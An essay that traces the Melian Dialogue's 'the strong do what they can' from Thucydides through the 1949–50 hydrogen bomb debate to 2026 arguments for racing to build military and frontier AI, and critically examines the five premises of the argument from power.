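# "The strong do what they can": power politics as a justification for developing dangerous technology

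## What the Athenians told Melos, and how the sentence is read

The Melian Dialogue is a short passage in the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian historian Thucydides' account of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BC). In it, Athenian envoys tell the leaders of Melos, a small Aegean island, that justice counts only between equals and that otherwise, in the best-known English version, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Politicians, journalists and scholars of international relations now quote the line as a law of world politics. Some people conclude from it that if power decides what happens between states, a state had better build the most powerful weapons it can, including weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI), before its rivals do. Whether that conclusion holds depends mostly on matters unrelated to ancient Greece. But the line's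 authority comes from Thucydides, so it matters what he wrote and who is speaking.

### The ultimatum and the siege

In 416 BC Athens ruled the sea and nearly all the islands of the Aegean. The Melians, colonists of Sparta, had refused to join the empire. They stayed neutral until Athenian troops laid waste their land, then became open enemies. According to Thucydides in *The Melian Dialogue*, Athens sent thirty-eight ships against them that summer, eight of them from allies, with about 1,500 Athenian soldiers and as many again from allied states. *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, by the classicist Brian Bosworth (2009), puts the population of Melos at perhaps 3,000, which would mean about one invading soldier for each inhabitant.

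Before doing any damage, the generals sent envoys to negotiate. The Melian leaders would not let them address the people and heard them in a closed meeting. The envoys said they would not claim that beating the Persians two generations earlier gave Athens a right to its empire, or pretend that Melos had injured them. They did not want to hear about justice from the Melians either. They said practical people know that justice depends on "the equality of power to compel". The famous sentence follows (book 5, chapter 89, cited as 5.89). The envoys would discuss only how Melos could save itself.

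Since they could not talk about justice, the Melians appealed to Athenian interests. They argued that Athens should preserve some principle of fair dealing for people in danger because it might need that principle itself one day. Its fall, they warned, would bring terrible vengeance and serve as an example to the world (5.90). The envoys were unmoved. They said that if Athens lost its empire, it had much more to fear from revenge by its own subjects than from conquest by another ruling power such as Sparta.

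The Melians then offered to be neutral and friendly. The envoys refused, for a reason that people who quote the famous line tend to leave out. They said Athens' subjects assumed that any island still independent was too strong for Athens, or that Athens was afraid to attack it. Those subjects would take friendship with Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness, and Melian hatred as evidence of Athenian power. So the stronger side was acting partly from fear, above all fear of the people it already ruled. The Melians replied that an attack on a neutral would turn every other neutral into an enemy. The envoys thought this unlikely because mainland states felt free and would be slow to take precautions. They were more worried about islanders.

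That left the Melians to hope for help from the gods and Sparta. The envoys answered the appeal to the gods with their broadest claim, that it is "a general and necessary law of nature to rule whatever one can" (5.105). They said Athens had not made this law and would not be the last to use it, and that Melos would act the same way if it had the same power. They also predicted, correctly, that Sparta would not risk a sea crossing for the sake of honour.

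The Athenians offered the Melians an alliance under which they would pay tribute and keep their property. The Melians answered that they would not give up in a moment a liberty their city had enjoyed for 700 years. The Athenians built a wall around the city and left a garrison to starve it. The defenders broke through parts of the line, but Athenian reinforcements came, someone inside betrayed the city, and in the winter Melos surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed all the men of military age whom they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and later settled 500 of their own colonists on the island. Thucydides reports this in a couple of sentences, without comment.

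### The missing "must"

The familiar wording differs slightly from the Greek. In The New York Review of Books in 2010, the classicist Mary Beard argued that the line owes its force to the balance between "what they can" and "what they must", and that "what they must" was added in translation. Simon Hornblower, who wrote a line-by-line commentary on Thucydides, prefers "the weak have to comply". Beard thinks even this goes too far, because the Greek literally means only that the weak comply. She attributes the familiar version partly to Richard Crawley, a nineteenth-century Oxford classicist.

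Translators added the "must" because the Greek leaves the second verb without an object. The clause runs roughly "possible things the superior do, and the weak concede". Sententiae Antiquae's *The Strong and the Weak* (2025), a post on a classics blog, compares several translations. Benjamin Jowett and Rex Warner each supplied an object to match that of the first verb. In Jowett's version the weak "grant what they must", and in Warner's they "accept what they have to accept". Thomas Hobbes, translating in 1629, had the weak yield to "such conditions as they can get", which leaves them some room to bargain. The blog's own literal translation says the weak "allow it". Neville Morley, a classicist at Exeter who studies the modern use of Thucydides, comes close to this in *Mark Carney invoked Thucydides at Davos* (2026), an article for The Conversation, with "such things as are possible, the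 superior exact and the weak give up".

With "must", the sentence states a necessity that binds the weak, like a law of physics. Without it, the envoys are describing what each side does, and the weak can refuse to concede. The Melians did refuse, so the generalisation about the weak was false of the people who first heard it, though they died for refusing. The verb for the strong matters too, because the Greek can mean "do" or "exact", and Beard notes that one Renaissance scholar took it as "extort".

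The half of the sentence that few people quote contains a word for necessity. In it, the envoys say that people decide questions of justice when there is *equal compulsion* on both sides. Bosworth takes this to mean that states settle disputes on fair terms when each has a pressing reason to settle, whatever their relative size. He thinks many readers are mistaken in taking it to mean that only states of about equal strength can owe each other justice. Athens and Sparta both needed peace in 421 BC, so they could agree on terms that each called fair. Four years earlier only Sparta had needed it, and the talks collapsed. Athens could also deal justly with a much smaller state, such as Corcyra, when they faced a common threat. This claim is more interesting and less gloomy than "might makes right", because the pressures on a strong state can change even when its strength does not.

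The envoys were still harsh. They had an army outside the walls, and at 5.105 they do speak of necessity, though there they say it compels the strong to rule.

### What other speakers said, and what happened to Athens

Thucydides explained early in his history (1.22) that he could not reproduce speakers' exact words, so he gave them what seemed appropriate to the occasion while keeping as close as he could to the overall sense of what they had said. He was in exile in 416 BC and did not hear the talks at Melos. Bosworth believes that something like the dialogue took place and that its gist became known. Other scholars, going back to the Greek critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus in the first century BC, have found it incredible that Athenian officers would talk like this. In either case, the opinion is the envoys', and other speakers in the history hold different ones.

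In 432 BC, on the eve of the war, Athenian envoys at Sparta defended their empire (1.75–76). They said Athens had acquired it and kept it out of fear, honour and interest, as anyone else would have done. This anticipates the argument at Melos, but these envoys also said that Athens had earned its position by its service against Persia, and they asked for credit for treating its subjects more justly than its power obliged it to. Sixteen years later, the envoys at Melos had dropped both claims. The "law" they cited instead was only half of what Hermocrates, a Syracusan statesman, says elsewhere in the work. As Bosworth points out, Hermocrates thinks it is human nature to rule those who yield and equally human to resist attack (4.61). By that account, the Melians were following human nature as much as the Athenians were.

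The debate over Mytilene is even harder to reconcile with a law of power (3.36–49). Mytilene, a city on Lesbos, revolted against Athens in 428 BC and surrendered the next year. The Athenian assembly angrily voted to kill every adult man and enslave the women and children, and it sent a ship with the order. The next day people had second thoughts and the assembly met again. Cleon, who led the case for the massacre, argued that pity and changes of mind are dangerous to an empire. Diodotus opposed him by appealing to Athens' interests rather than to pity. He argued that if rebels expect death whatever they do, they will hold out to the end, and Athens will be left with ruined cities that pay nothing. He won narrowly. A second ship arrived just in time to stop the killing, although Athens still executed the men it held most responsible for the revolt.

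Athens had complete power over both Mytilene and Melos but destroyed only Melos, so its power cannot explain the difference. In the debate over Mytilene, a speaker made a good argument about Athenian interests, and the voters, already uneasy, listened. Athens could still be merciless to rebels, and in 421 BC it killed the men of Scione, another rebel city, and enslaved the rest. The phrase "what they can" describes the limit of a strong state's power, but it doesn't tell us what the state will choose to do within that limit.

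In 415 BC, within months of the fall of Melos, Athens sent a huge expedition to conquer Sicily. Two years later Athens had lost the entire force. Subject cities revolted, Persia paid for a Spartan fleet, and by 404 BC Athens was under siege and starving. According to the historian Xenophon, the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians.

When Athens surrendered, according to Xenophon's account as translated in Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*, the Corinthians and Thebans led a call among the Greek states to refuse any peace and destroy the city. The Spartans rejected this, saying they would not enslave a Greek city that had done such great things for Greece at the time of its greatest danger, meaning the Persian invasion. Athens lost its fleet, its empire and its walls, but the city survived.

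Both sides at Melos could have claimed this outcome. The Athenian envoys had said that Sparta was less to be feared than rebellious subjects, and Sparta did prove lenient. But the Melians had said that Athens might one day need others to respect a principle that its own power could not enforce, and within twelve years it did. Sparta said it spared the Athenians because of their service against Persia, which the envoys had dismissed at Melos as fine phrases. Sparta may well have wanted Athens to survive as a counterweight to Thebes, but its restraint also helped it later. When Sparta needed Athenian help against Thebes around 370 BC, its envoys reminded the Athenian assembly that Thebes had wanted Athens destroyed and Sparta had prevented it. Xenophon, in *Hellenica*, judged this to be among their weightiest arguments.

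### How readers take it

The reading that matters most for weapons policy, which treats the envoys' sentence as a discovery about politics, is fairly recent. Morley's *Thucydides and International Relations* recounts that during the First World War, British writers compared German policy to the Athenian speeches at Melos to condemn it. After the Second World War, scholars in the new discipline of international relations, especially in the United States, adopted Thucydides as a founder, and the dialogue became a classic statement of how states behave. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer is the best-known living scholar in this line. Morley reports in The Conversation that Mearsheimer credits Thucydides with identifying the basic principle that, with no authority above states, international law applies only where it suits the strategic interests of the powerful. On this view,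 the fate of Melos shows what happens to people who forget that principle.

Readers in an older tradition see the dialogue as a portrait of arrogance. Dionysius thought the speeches disgraceful. George Grote, the Victorian historian of Greece, believed that Thucydides had composed them to show a disdainful conqueror at the height of his confidence. These readers rely heavily on the Sicilian expedition, which comes next in the narrative and whose failure looks like punishment. The placement is suggestive, but Thucydides never says that Athens lost in Sicily because of what it did at Melos, and the killing at Melos did Athens no visible harm at the time.

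Bosworth, whose essay first appeared in 1993, shifts the blame from the Athenians to the Melians. He argues that no appeal to justice could have stopped the attack, because the assembly had already ordered the conquest and generals who went home without it risked prosecution. The only open question was whether Melos would fall with or without bloodshed. The envoys were blunt because they faced a small ruling group that had its own reasons to fight on and didn't want the people to hear the terms. Bosworth's title uses the word "humanitarian" because he thinks the harsh talk was meant to save lives. He adds that Thucydides writes with open grief about a massacre in the little town of Mycalessus, where nobody had any warning, but shows no such feeling for Melos. In Bosworth's view, Thucydides thought the Melians should have surrendered at once.

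Bosworth's argument is hard to fault as advice to the Melians, but it is flawed as a defence of the envoys. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who tells a child's parents that children belong with their parents, that theirs will come home only if they pay him, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may be wise to pay, but the kidnapper has made the second step true himself and talks as if he had no control over it. Athens likewise presented the danger to Melos as a fact of nature, though it had created that danger by a vote and could have ended it by another, as it had at Mytilene. Bosworth's case also depends on how hopeless the odds were. He grants that the Athenians had themselves defied Persia in 480 BC, but replies that they had the strongest navy in Greece, a network of allies and somewhere to flee. His verdict on Melos therefore covers states with no such resources,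 and few states are as alone as Melos was.

Morley thinks Thucydides meant the dialogue to be a puzzle. A single speech would have been enough to show imperial arrogance, but Thucydides wrote an exchange in which both sides reason badly in places. The Athenian envoys may not have believed their own doctrine, since they were trying to frighten Melos into surrender. The Melian leaders relied on the gods and risked the whole city to keep their own position. Morley concludes in The Conversation that Thucydides gives us a powerful and controversial idea without telling us what to think about it.

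This seems the soundest of the readings, and it means that no one can cite Thucydides as an authority for the claim that the strong do what they can. He reports that some Athenians made the claim when it served them, and he records other occasions when it failed. The claim could still be true, but it would have to be shown from evidence about how states behave.

### The line in 2026

The dialogue came back into the news in January 2026. On 3 January American forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. Two days later Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff for policy, was asked on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026) who was now running Venezuela, and he said the United States was. People could talk all they wanted about "international niceties", he said, but the real world is "governed by strength, that is governed by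 force, that is governed by power". He called these "iron laws" that had existed "since the beginning of time", and later added that under President Trump the United States would "conduct ourselves as a superpower".

Miller did not mention Thucydides in the interview. The closest parallel to his words is the law of nature at 5.105, which the envoys likewise said they had found already in existence. When Tapper asked about Greenland, the Danish territory that Trump wanted for the United States, Miller said that nobody was going to fight the United States over it. This parallels the other half of 5.89, the expectation that the weak will give up. Unlike the envoys, who refused to offer any justification, Miller said that Venezuelans would be richer and safer, and the American ambassador to the United Nations was calling the raid a law-enforcement operation based on criminal indictments. Trump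 sounded less interested in justification. In a discussion broadcast by OPB, the reporter Peter Baker recalled that Trump, asked what restrained his power globally, had named only his own morality.

On 20 January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, quoted the line at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He argued against its gloom in the speech (Carney 2026, in *Davos 2026*), though many people took the quotation as an endorsement. He complained that people present the aphorism "as inevitable", and that countries go along in the hope that compliance will keep them safe. "Well, it won't", he said. He agreed with Miller that the rules-based order had always been partly a fiction, that the strongest had exempted themselves when it suited them, and that a country the rules no longer protect must protect itself. He said Canada would double its defence spending and speed up investment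 in energy, minerals and AI. But he also wanted middle-sized states to pool their strength and stop competing for a great power's favour. This is close to the Melians' warning that bullying one neutral teaches the others to combine. Melos never had such a coalition, and it is unclear whether Carney can build one.

Others have used the line this way before. In *Thucydides Traps*, Morley cites Woodrow Wilson, who asked in 1918 whether the strong should "do as they will and the weak suffer without redress" and plainly wanted the answer to be no.

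Carney and Miller disagree about what to do under what scholars call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules on them. The term does not imply disorder. Realism is the family of theories that explains world politics by states' pursuit of power and security under anarchy. Its critics give more weight to norms, the shared expectations about what states ought to do. Norms can shape conduct without enforcement, as Sparta's stated reason for sparing Athens suggests. The argument from Melos to weapons concerns dangerous technologies, those whose use, theft or failure could kill people on a very large scale or leave whole populations at someone else's mercy. Nuclear and biological weapons are the familiar examples. AI adds three more: autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action; frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models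 at a given time; and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

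## The argument from power to weapons, in five premises

The Athenian envoys did not advise anyone to build anything. Athens already had the strongest navy in Greece, and they told Melos to give in. A Melian who believed every word of theirs might have concluded that the city should surrender or find a better protector. To get from "the strong do what they can" to a weapons programme, a person has to add claims about rivals, about the technology, and about what a state in danger is entitled to do. Written out in full, the argument from power has five premises:

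1. Power, not justice, decides what happens between unequal states.
2. Without a world government, a state that wants to survive must arm.
3. This technology gives decisive power to whoever leads in it.
4. Rivals will build it whatever we do.
5. What a state must do to survive, it may do.

The conclusion is that building the technology is justified. People rarely state all five premises. A speech or newspaper column usually includes only premise 4, and the audience supplies the rest.

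Premises 1 to 4 are factual, although 3 and 4 are partly predictions, which nobody can check when the decision has to be made. The "must" in premise 2 is practical and refers to what a state needs to do to survive. Only premise 5 is a moral claim. Without it, the other four might explain why states build terrible weapons but could not justify building them, just as a historian can explain the massacre at Melos without approving of it.

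Each factual premise rules out an alternative to building the weapon. If power is not all that counts (premise 1), law and opinion may give a state some protection. If a state can survive without arming (premise 2), it may be able to rely on allies or geography. If the first state to build the weapon gains no decisive power (premise 3), a state can let a rival go first and make do with the weapons it has. The argument would be weakened most if premise 4 were false, because if rivals would have held back as long as the state did, building the weapon creates the danger the state wanted to escape.

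The premises don't have to be certain. If coming second would be fatal, even a modest chance that a rival will succeed is a reason to build, so people who are unsure about premise 4 often rely more on premise 3. But even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because premise 5 permits what survival requires, and a weapon that endangers its owner as much as the enemy may not be required.

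### A licence and a fear

The strong state's version of the argument is that rules do not bind it because it has power. This version relies almost entirely on premise 1. Nobody threatens the strong state's existence, so it can't claim the permission in premise 5 and can only argue that no one can stop it. That is a poor justification, because a burglar in a town without police could offer the same one.

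The threatened state argues from the fear that unless it builds the weapon, it will be at the mercy of those who do. This version of the argument uses all five premises and is much more persuasive, since most people think self-preservation excuses a good deal. Powerful states therefore tend to prefer it, and may sincerely believe it. Even at Melos, the Athenian envoys spoke of fear as well as strength.

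Joseph Stalin famously stated the fear in a speech to Soviet industrial managers in February 1931. He answered calls to slow industrialisation by listing those who had beaten the old Russia because it was backward, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese. Under the "jungle law" of capitalism, he said, the weak are in the wrong and the mighty are in the right. "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries," he warned, and the Soviet Union had to close the gap in ten years or go under.

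Germany invaded ten years later, and the Soviet Union survived partly because of the factories it had built. Admirers of the speech leave out that Stalin could not have foreseen that war in any detail, since Germany in 1931 was a republic with an army limited to 100,000 men. They also leave out that the state paid for imported machinery with grain taken from the peasants, millions of whom died in the famine of 1932–33. Premise 5 covers only the survival of the state, which is different from the survival of its people.

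In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that if India built the bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves, even go hungry, but would get one of their own. He dropped that condition after December 1971, when Pakistan lost a war with India and with it the eastern half of the country, which became Bangladesh. Bhutto took over what was left and started a weapons programme within weeks, more than two years before India's first nuclear test in 1974. Defeat had convinced him of premises 1 and 2, so he no longer needed proof of premise 4.

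### Three claims it resembles

The idea that "might makes right" goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, in which Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, says that justice is the advantage of the stronger. Rulers everywhere, he argues, make laws that suit themselves and call it just to obey them. Callicles, an ambitious Athenian in Plato's *Gorgias*, goes further, saying that the weak majority invented equality to hold the strong down and that by nature it is just for the better and stronger to have more. He cites the Persian invasion of Greece as an example.

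People who make the argument from power don't need to believe any of this. Most of them think conquest is wrong, and they want the weapon because they fear a wrong that nobody else will prevent. If Callicles were right, Melos would have had no complaint against Athens, whereas premise 5 implies that Melos would have been justified in building a device to sink the Athenian fleet.

Deterrence is the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. It requires weapons that can survive a first strike and an enemy who believes the state will use them. It doesn't require a lead over the enemy, or even the same kind of weapon. The argument from power goes beyond deterrence at premise 3, according to which a state in second place is in danger however many older weapons it has. A person can therefore support deterrence and still oppose developing a new weapon.

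Under premise 4, our rivals' choice does not depend on ours, but our own choice remains open. This is narrower than saying, as some people do, that technology cannot be stopped. If that were true of everyone, including us, there would be no decision to justify. Even if somebody is certain to build a technology, we still need premise 3 to give us a reason to be the one who builds it.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

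The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb illustrates all five premises, and most of the papers are now public. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. Within weeks of the test he was urging an intensive effort to build a far more powerful bomb called the Super. Atomic bombs release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In the Super, a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding it, so the explosion has no upper limit.

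The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. On 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme, but they disagreed about how to renounce one. Oppenheimer and five others wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not developing the Super. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the country could set an example by holding back. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the president invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build it.

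The commissioners then split three to two against development and reported this to the president in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Even the two dissenters, Strauss and Gordon Dean, suggested first approaching Moscow secretly about arms control and building the bomb if that failed.

Nobody in this debate disputed premise 2. Lewis Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, wrote that the United States "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy". He cited the naval ratios of the 1920s as a precedent, which is odd because they came from a treaty that limited fleets. His opponents also wanted to arm, and the advisory committee asked for more uranium and plutonium and for atomic weapons for the battlefield. Its members denied only that the country needed this particular weapon.

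They were further apart on premise 1. The committee's majority thought that reasonable people everywhere would see the Super as an intolerable threat to the human race, and that owning it would therefore harm American interests. Strauss replied that the Kremlin would not believe a renunciation and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to be moved by moral arguments. Senator Brien McMahon, in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, a letter from late 1949, thought that "disarmament by example" resembled appeasement. But he evidently thought that opinion had some power, because he also wanted the president to describe the Super to the United Nations so that public horror would push Moscow into accepting controls.

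Most of the disagreement was over premise 3. McMahon calculated that it would take about 143 fission bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. An attacker who used half a dozen Supers on the enemy's main industrial areas would have hundreds of fission bombs left for the air bases from which the enemy might hit back. If Russia got the Super first, he wrote, catastrophe would be "all but certain". The committee's majority answered that the United States already had a large stock of atomic bombs, and that reprisals with these would be about as effective. The commissioners added that by 1956 a Super programme might not greatly increase the area American forces could destroy, compared with making more fission bombs. They also argued that the weapon might leave the United States more exposed than Russia, because a ship could carry a Super of almost any size into a harbour.

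McMahon thought his opponents contradicted themselves by calling the Super uniquely terrible and also saying it would add little. But both can be true if few targets are big enough to need one. McMahon himself put Moscow at about 120 square miles and Leningrad at about 110, and he reported his opponents' view that Russia had hardly any other targets on that scale. His point about the air bases was better, because retaliation works only if enough bombs and bombers survive the first attack, and the committee did not discuss that.

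The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) stated premise 4 almost word for word when they wrote that an American decision not to develop the weapon "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". The committee's majority doubted that the Russians would have a Super within ten years, and also replied that an American programme would not deter them from starting their own. That is a sensible reason not to expect much from building the weapon, but it hardly answers the Chiefs, who also thought the Russians would act regardless of what America did.

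Fermi and Rabi's stronger reply was that each side could check the other's promise without sending inspectors. Nobody could be sure that a Super worked without exploding one, and other countries could probably detect a test. McMahon called such a promise "a mere paper pledge" and asked what good it would do to learn that Russia nearly had the weapon if the United States was far behind.

On premise 5, the Chiefs wrote that the military considerations "decisively outweigh" any moral objections. McMahon saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He wrote, "Our first duty consists in doing what is necessary to win". Winning is more than surviving, though McMahon believed that the country could not survive a war with Russia without winning it.

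President Harry Truman gave the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman. They brought him their recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1982, using an account by Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said, "In that case, we have no choice."

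Truman had asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. Premise 4 depends on two further questions, whether they would build it and whether they would do so regardless of what the United States did. According to Bundy, Acheson's advisers had already agreed that they must assume the Russians were going ahead.

Truman (1950) announced the decision mildly in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, saying that he had directed the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", the hydrogen bomb included. Inside the government, the immediate task was to find out whether the bomb was feasible. The officials who recommended this saw the risk in it. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of strategy that Truman ordered the same day, quotes their question whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". It did, and in March Truman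 secretly ordered an all-out effort. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and a 1990 article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) holds that his case definitely influenced the March order.

### Was there a missed chance?

On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded Mike, a device with a yield of 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT), roughly 1,000 times that of the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953. Strauss took the Soviet test as proof that Truman had acted just in time. He wrote that if the United States had waited for that test before starting, there was no reason to think it would have had time to catch up.

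The physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, rejected this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in Scientific American in 1975. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was not a Super. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, put the Soviet bomb's yield at 400 kilotons in a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books. That was less than the 500 kilotons of an ordinary fission bomb the Americans had tested in November 1952. The Soviets tested their first true Super, at 1.6 megatons, in November 1955. By then the United States had tested a 15-megaton design that an aircraft could carry.

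York then asked what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had gone ahead. He assumed that the Americans would have kept improving their fission bombs and would have started a crash programme as soon as they detected the Soviet test of August 1953. With better computers and three more years of basic research, they would have had a Super between September 1955 and April 1956. In the worst plausible case, the Russians would have had theirs in November 1955, as they did. A gap of a few months either way would have meant little, because building a large stock of weapons from a tested device takes years.

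York thought it more likely that the Russians would have taken until 1957 or 1958. They had learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. If he is right, premise 4 was only partly true. The Russians would have tried in any case, but how soon they succeeded depended in part on what the Americans did. York thought the chance that restraint would have prevented the bomb altogether was well below even, but that preventing it was worth a small risk.

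Bundy found York convincing on the technology but not on the politics. He thought no president could have survived renouncing the bomb and then watching the Russians test one. In his view, Truman chose correctly between the two options his advisers presented, to race or to renounce, but the advisers should have presented more. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, which each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory, just as the Americans had detected the Soviet bomb in 1949. This was a more practical form of Fermi and Rabi's idea. Bundy found no sign that anyone asked the two men to develop it or that Acheson ever studied it.

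Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, believed that Moscow would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as either a trick or stupidity. According to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, the response would have been to avoid the trap and exploit the stupidity. In his memoirs, quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he described his position at the time as "practically a mirror image" of that of Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's chief American advocate. He had been certain that the work was indispensable. The threatened state's version of the argument was therefore persuasive in both countries, with each country's programme serving as evidence in the other.

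Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and did not witness Stalin's decisions, but what historians know of Stalin supports his view. Peierls, summarising the historian David Holloway's research, reports that Stalin feared the United States would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. Stalin also suspected that the American plan for international control of atomic energy was meant to make the monopoly permanent. He was therefore unlikely to follow an American example, and Bundy notes that Oppenheimer and Conant never gave solid reasons for their hope that he would.

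But Sakharov's view doesn't refute York, who had already assumed that the Russians would ignore American restraint. York argued that the United States could have safely held back anyway. So premise 4 can be largely true and the argument can still fail at premise 3, because a Soviet head start would not have been decisive. York had hindsight, though. In November 1949 Strauss thought that the bomb might take only two years and that a Soviet project could be "well along to completion". Given those fears, Truman's decision was reasonable, even if he had more choice than he thought.

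Sakharov's remark does not refute the case for a test ban either, since he was talking about an American renunciation and not an agreement that bound both sides. Stalin might well have refused, and Bundy did not claim otherwise. But the United States would have risked little by proposing a ban, and if York's dates are roughly right, it could have recovered from a Soviet breach. The opportunity existed only until one side tested. Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, pressed Acheson to seek an agreement before the Mike test. Acheson would not try to change the plan, which by then had too much technical success and political support behind it.

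## How the argument is made for AI and AI weapons

Truman's advisers debated the hydrogen bomb in secret, and only a government could have built one. The debate about AI is mostly public, and private companies build most of the systems. People use the argument from power to defend AI in weapons and military command, faster development of frontier AI, and lighter regulation. Someone can consistently accept one of these without accepting the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, but he also wants development to slow down and governments to require outside scrutiny of it.

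### Weapons and command

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defense), sent his commanders an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The strategy set out to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth treated "the AI arms race" as an established fact, though scholars dispute the description. He reasoned that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

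That step depends on premise 3, because speed wins only if it gives the leader an advantage that a slower rival can't soon match. Hegseth took premise 4 for granted. His memo refers to adversaries several times without naming one or describing what any of them is building. In a speech reported by Asianet Newsable, he said the United States was done "running a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race".

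Most of the projects in the memo concern planning, intelligence, simulation and office work. One will develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The unclassified text does not order weapons that choose their own targets. But Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted obstacles removed in areas including testing and certification.

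He also told the department to assume that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. He gave no evidence for this assumption, and it is unlikely to hold for everything the strategy covers. If a program that drafts contracts makes mistakes, people can correct them, so the department loses little by adopting it early, but a program that recommends targets can get the wrong people killed before anyone notices the fault.

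Hegseth told officials to weigh such risks "as if we were at war". Premise 5 is easiest to accept in wartime, when a state's survival may really be in doubt, but Hegseth claimed the same permission in peacetime.

The strategy combines a threatened state's fear with a strong state's freedom to do what it can. Hegseth wrote that the United States was already ahead of its adversaries, and his stated aim was "Military AI Dominance". The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promised to make the country "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink called success "not optional" because American dominance in air and space depended on it. A state can defend itself with much less than dominance, though some realists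 think nothing less is safe. In 2024, before this administration, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College had already argued for empowered military AI, meaning systems with some authority to act.

The memo led to a public fight with Anthropic. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth said the department must use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services. Anthropic already supplied the department, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Hegseth set the company a deadline to drop both exceptions, and Amodei refused. He said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national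 defence. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Both sides accepted most of the argument from power, since both wanted the American military to have better AI than its rivals. They disagreed about who should set the limits. The department had a good argument that didn't depend on power, which was that elected governments, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters for how they wage war. But "any lawful use" rules out very little when it comes to autonomous weapons, because little law covers them and the department can rewrite its own policies.

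### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for racing to build frontier AI in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that the United States had to get there before China, and that the government would end up running the project. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Both proposals rest on premise 3.

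In September 2026 some of the people leading the AI race asked to slow it down. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Four days later Amodei published his essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon said they supported a coordinated slowdown.

President Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". This is premise 3. He did not say what the winner would gain, or how anyone would know that the race was over.

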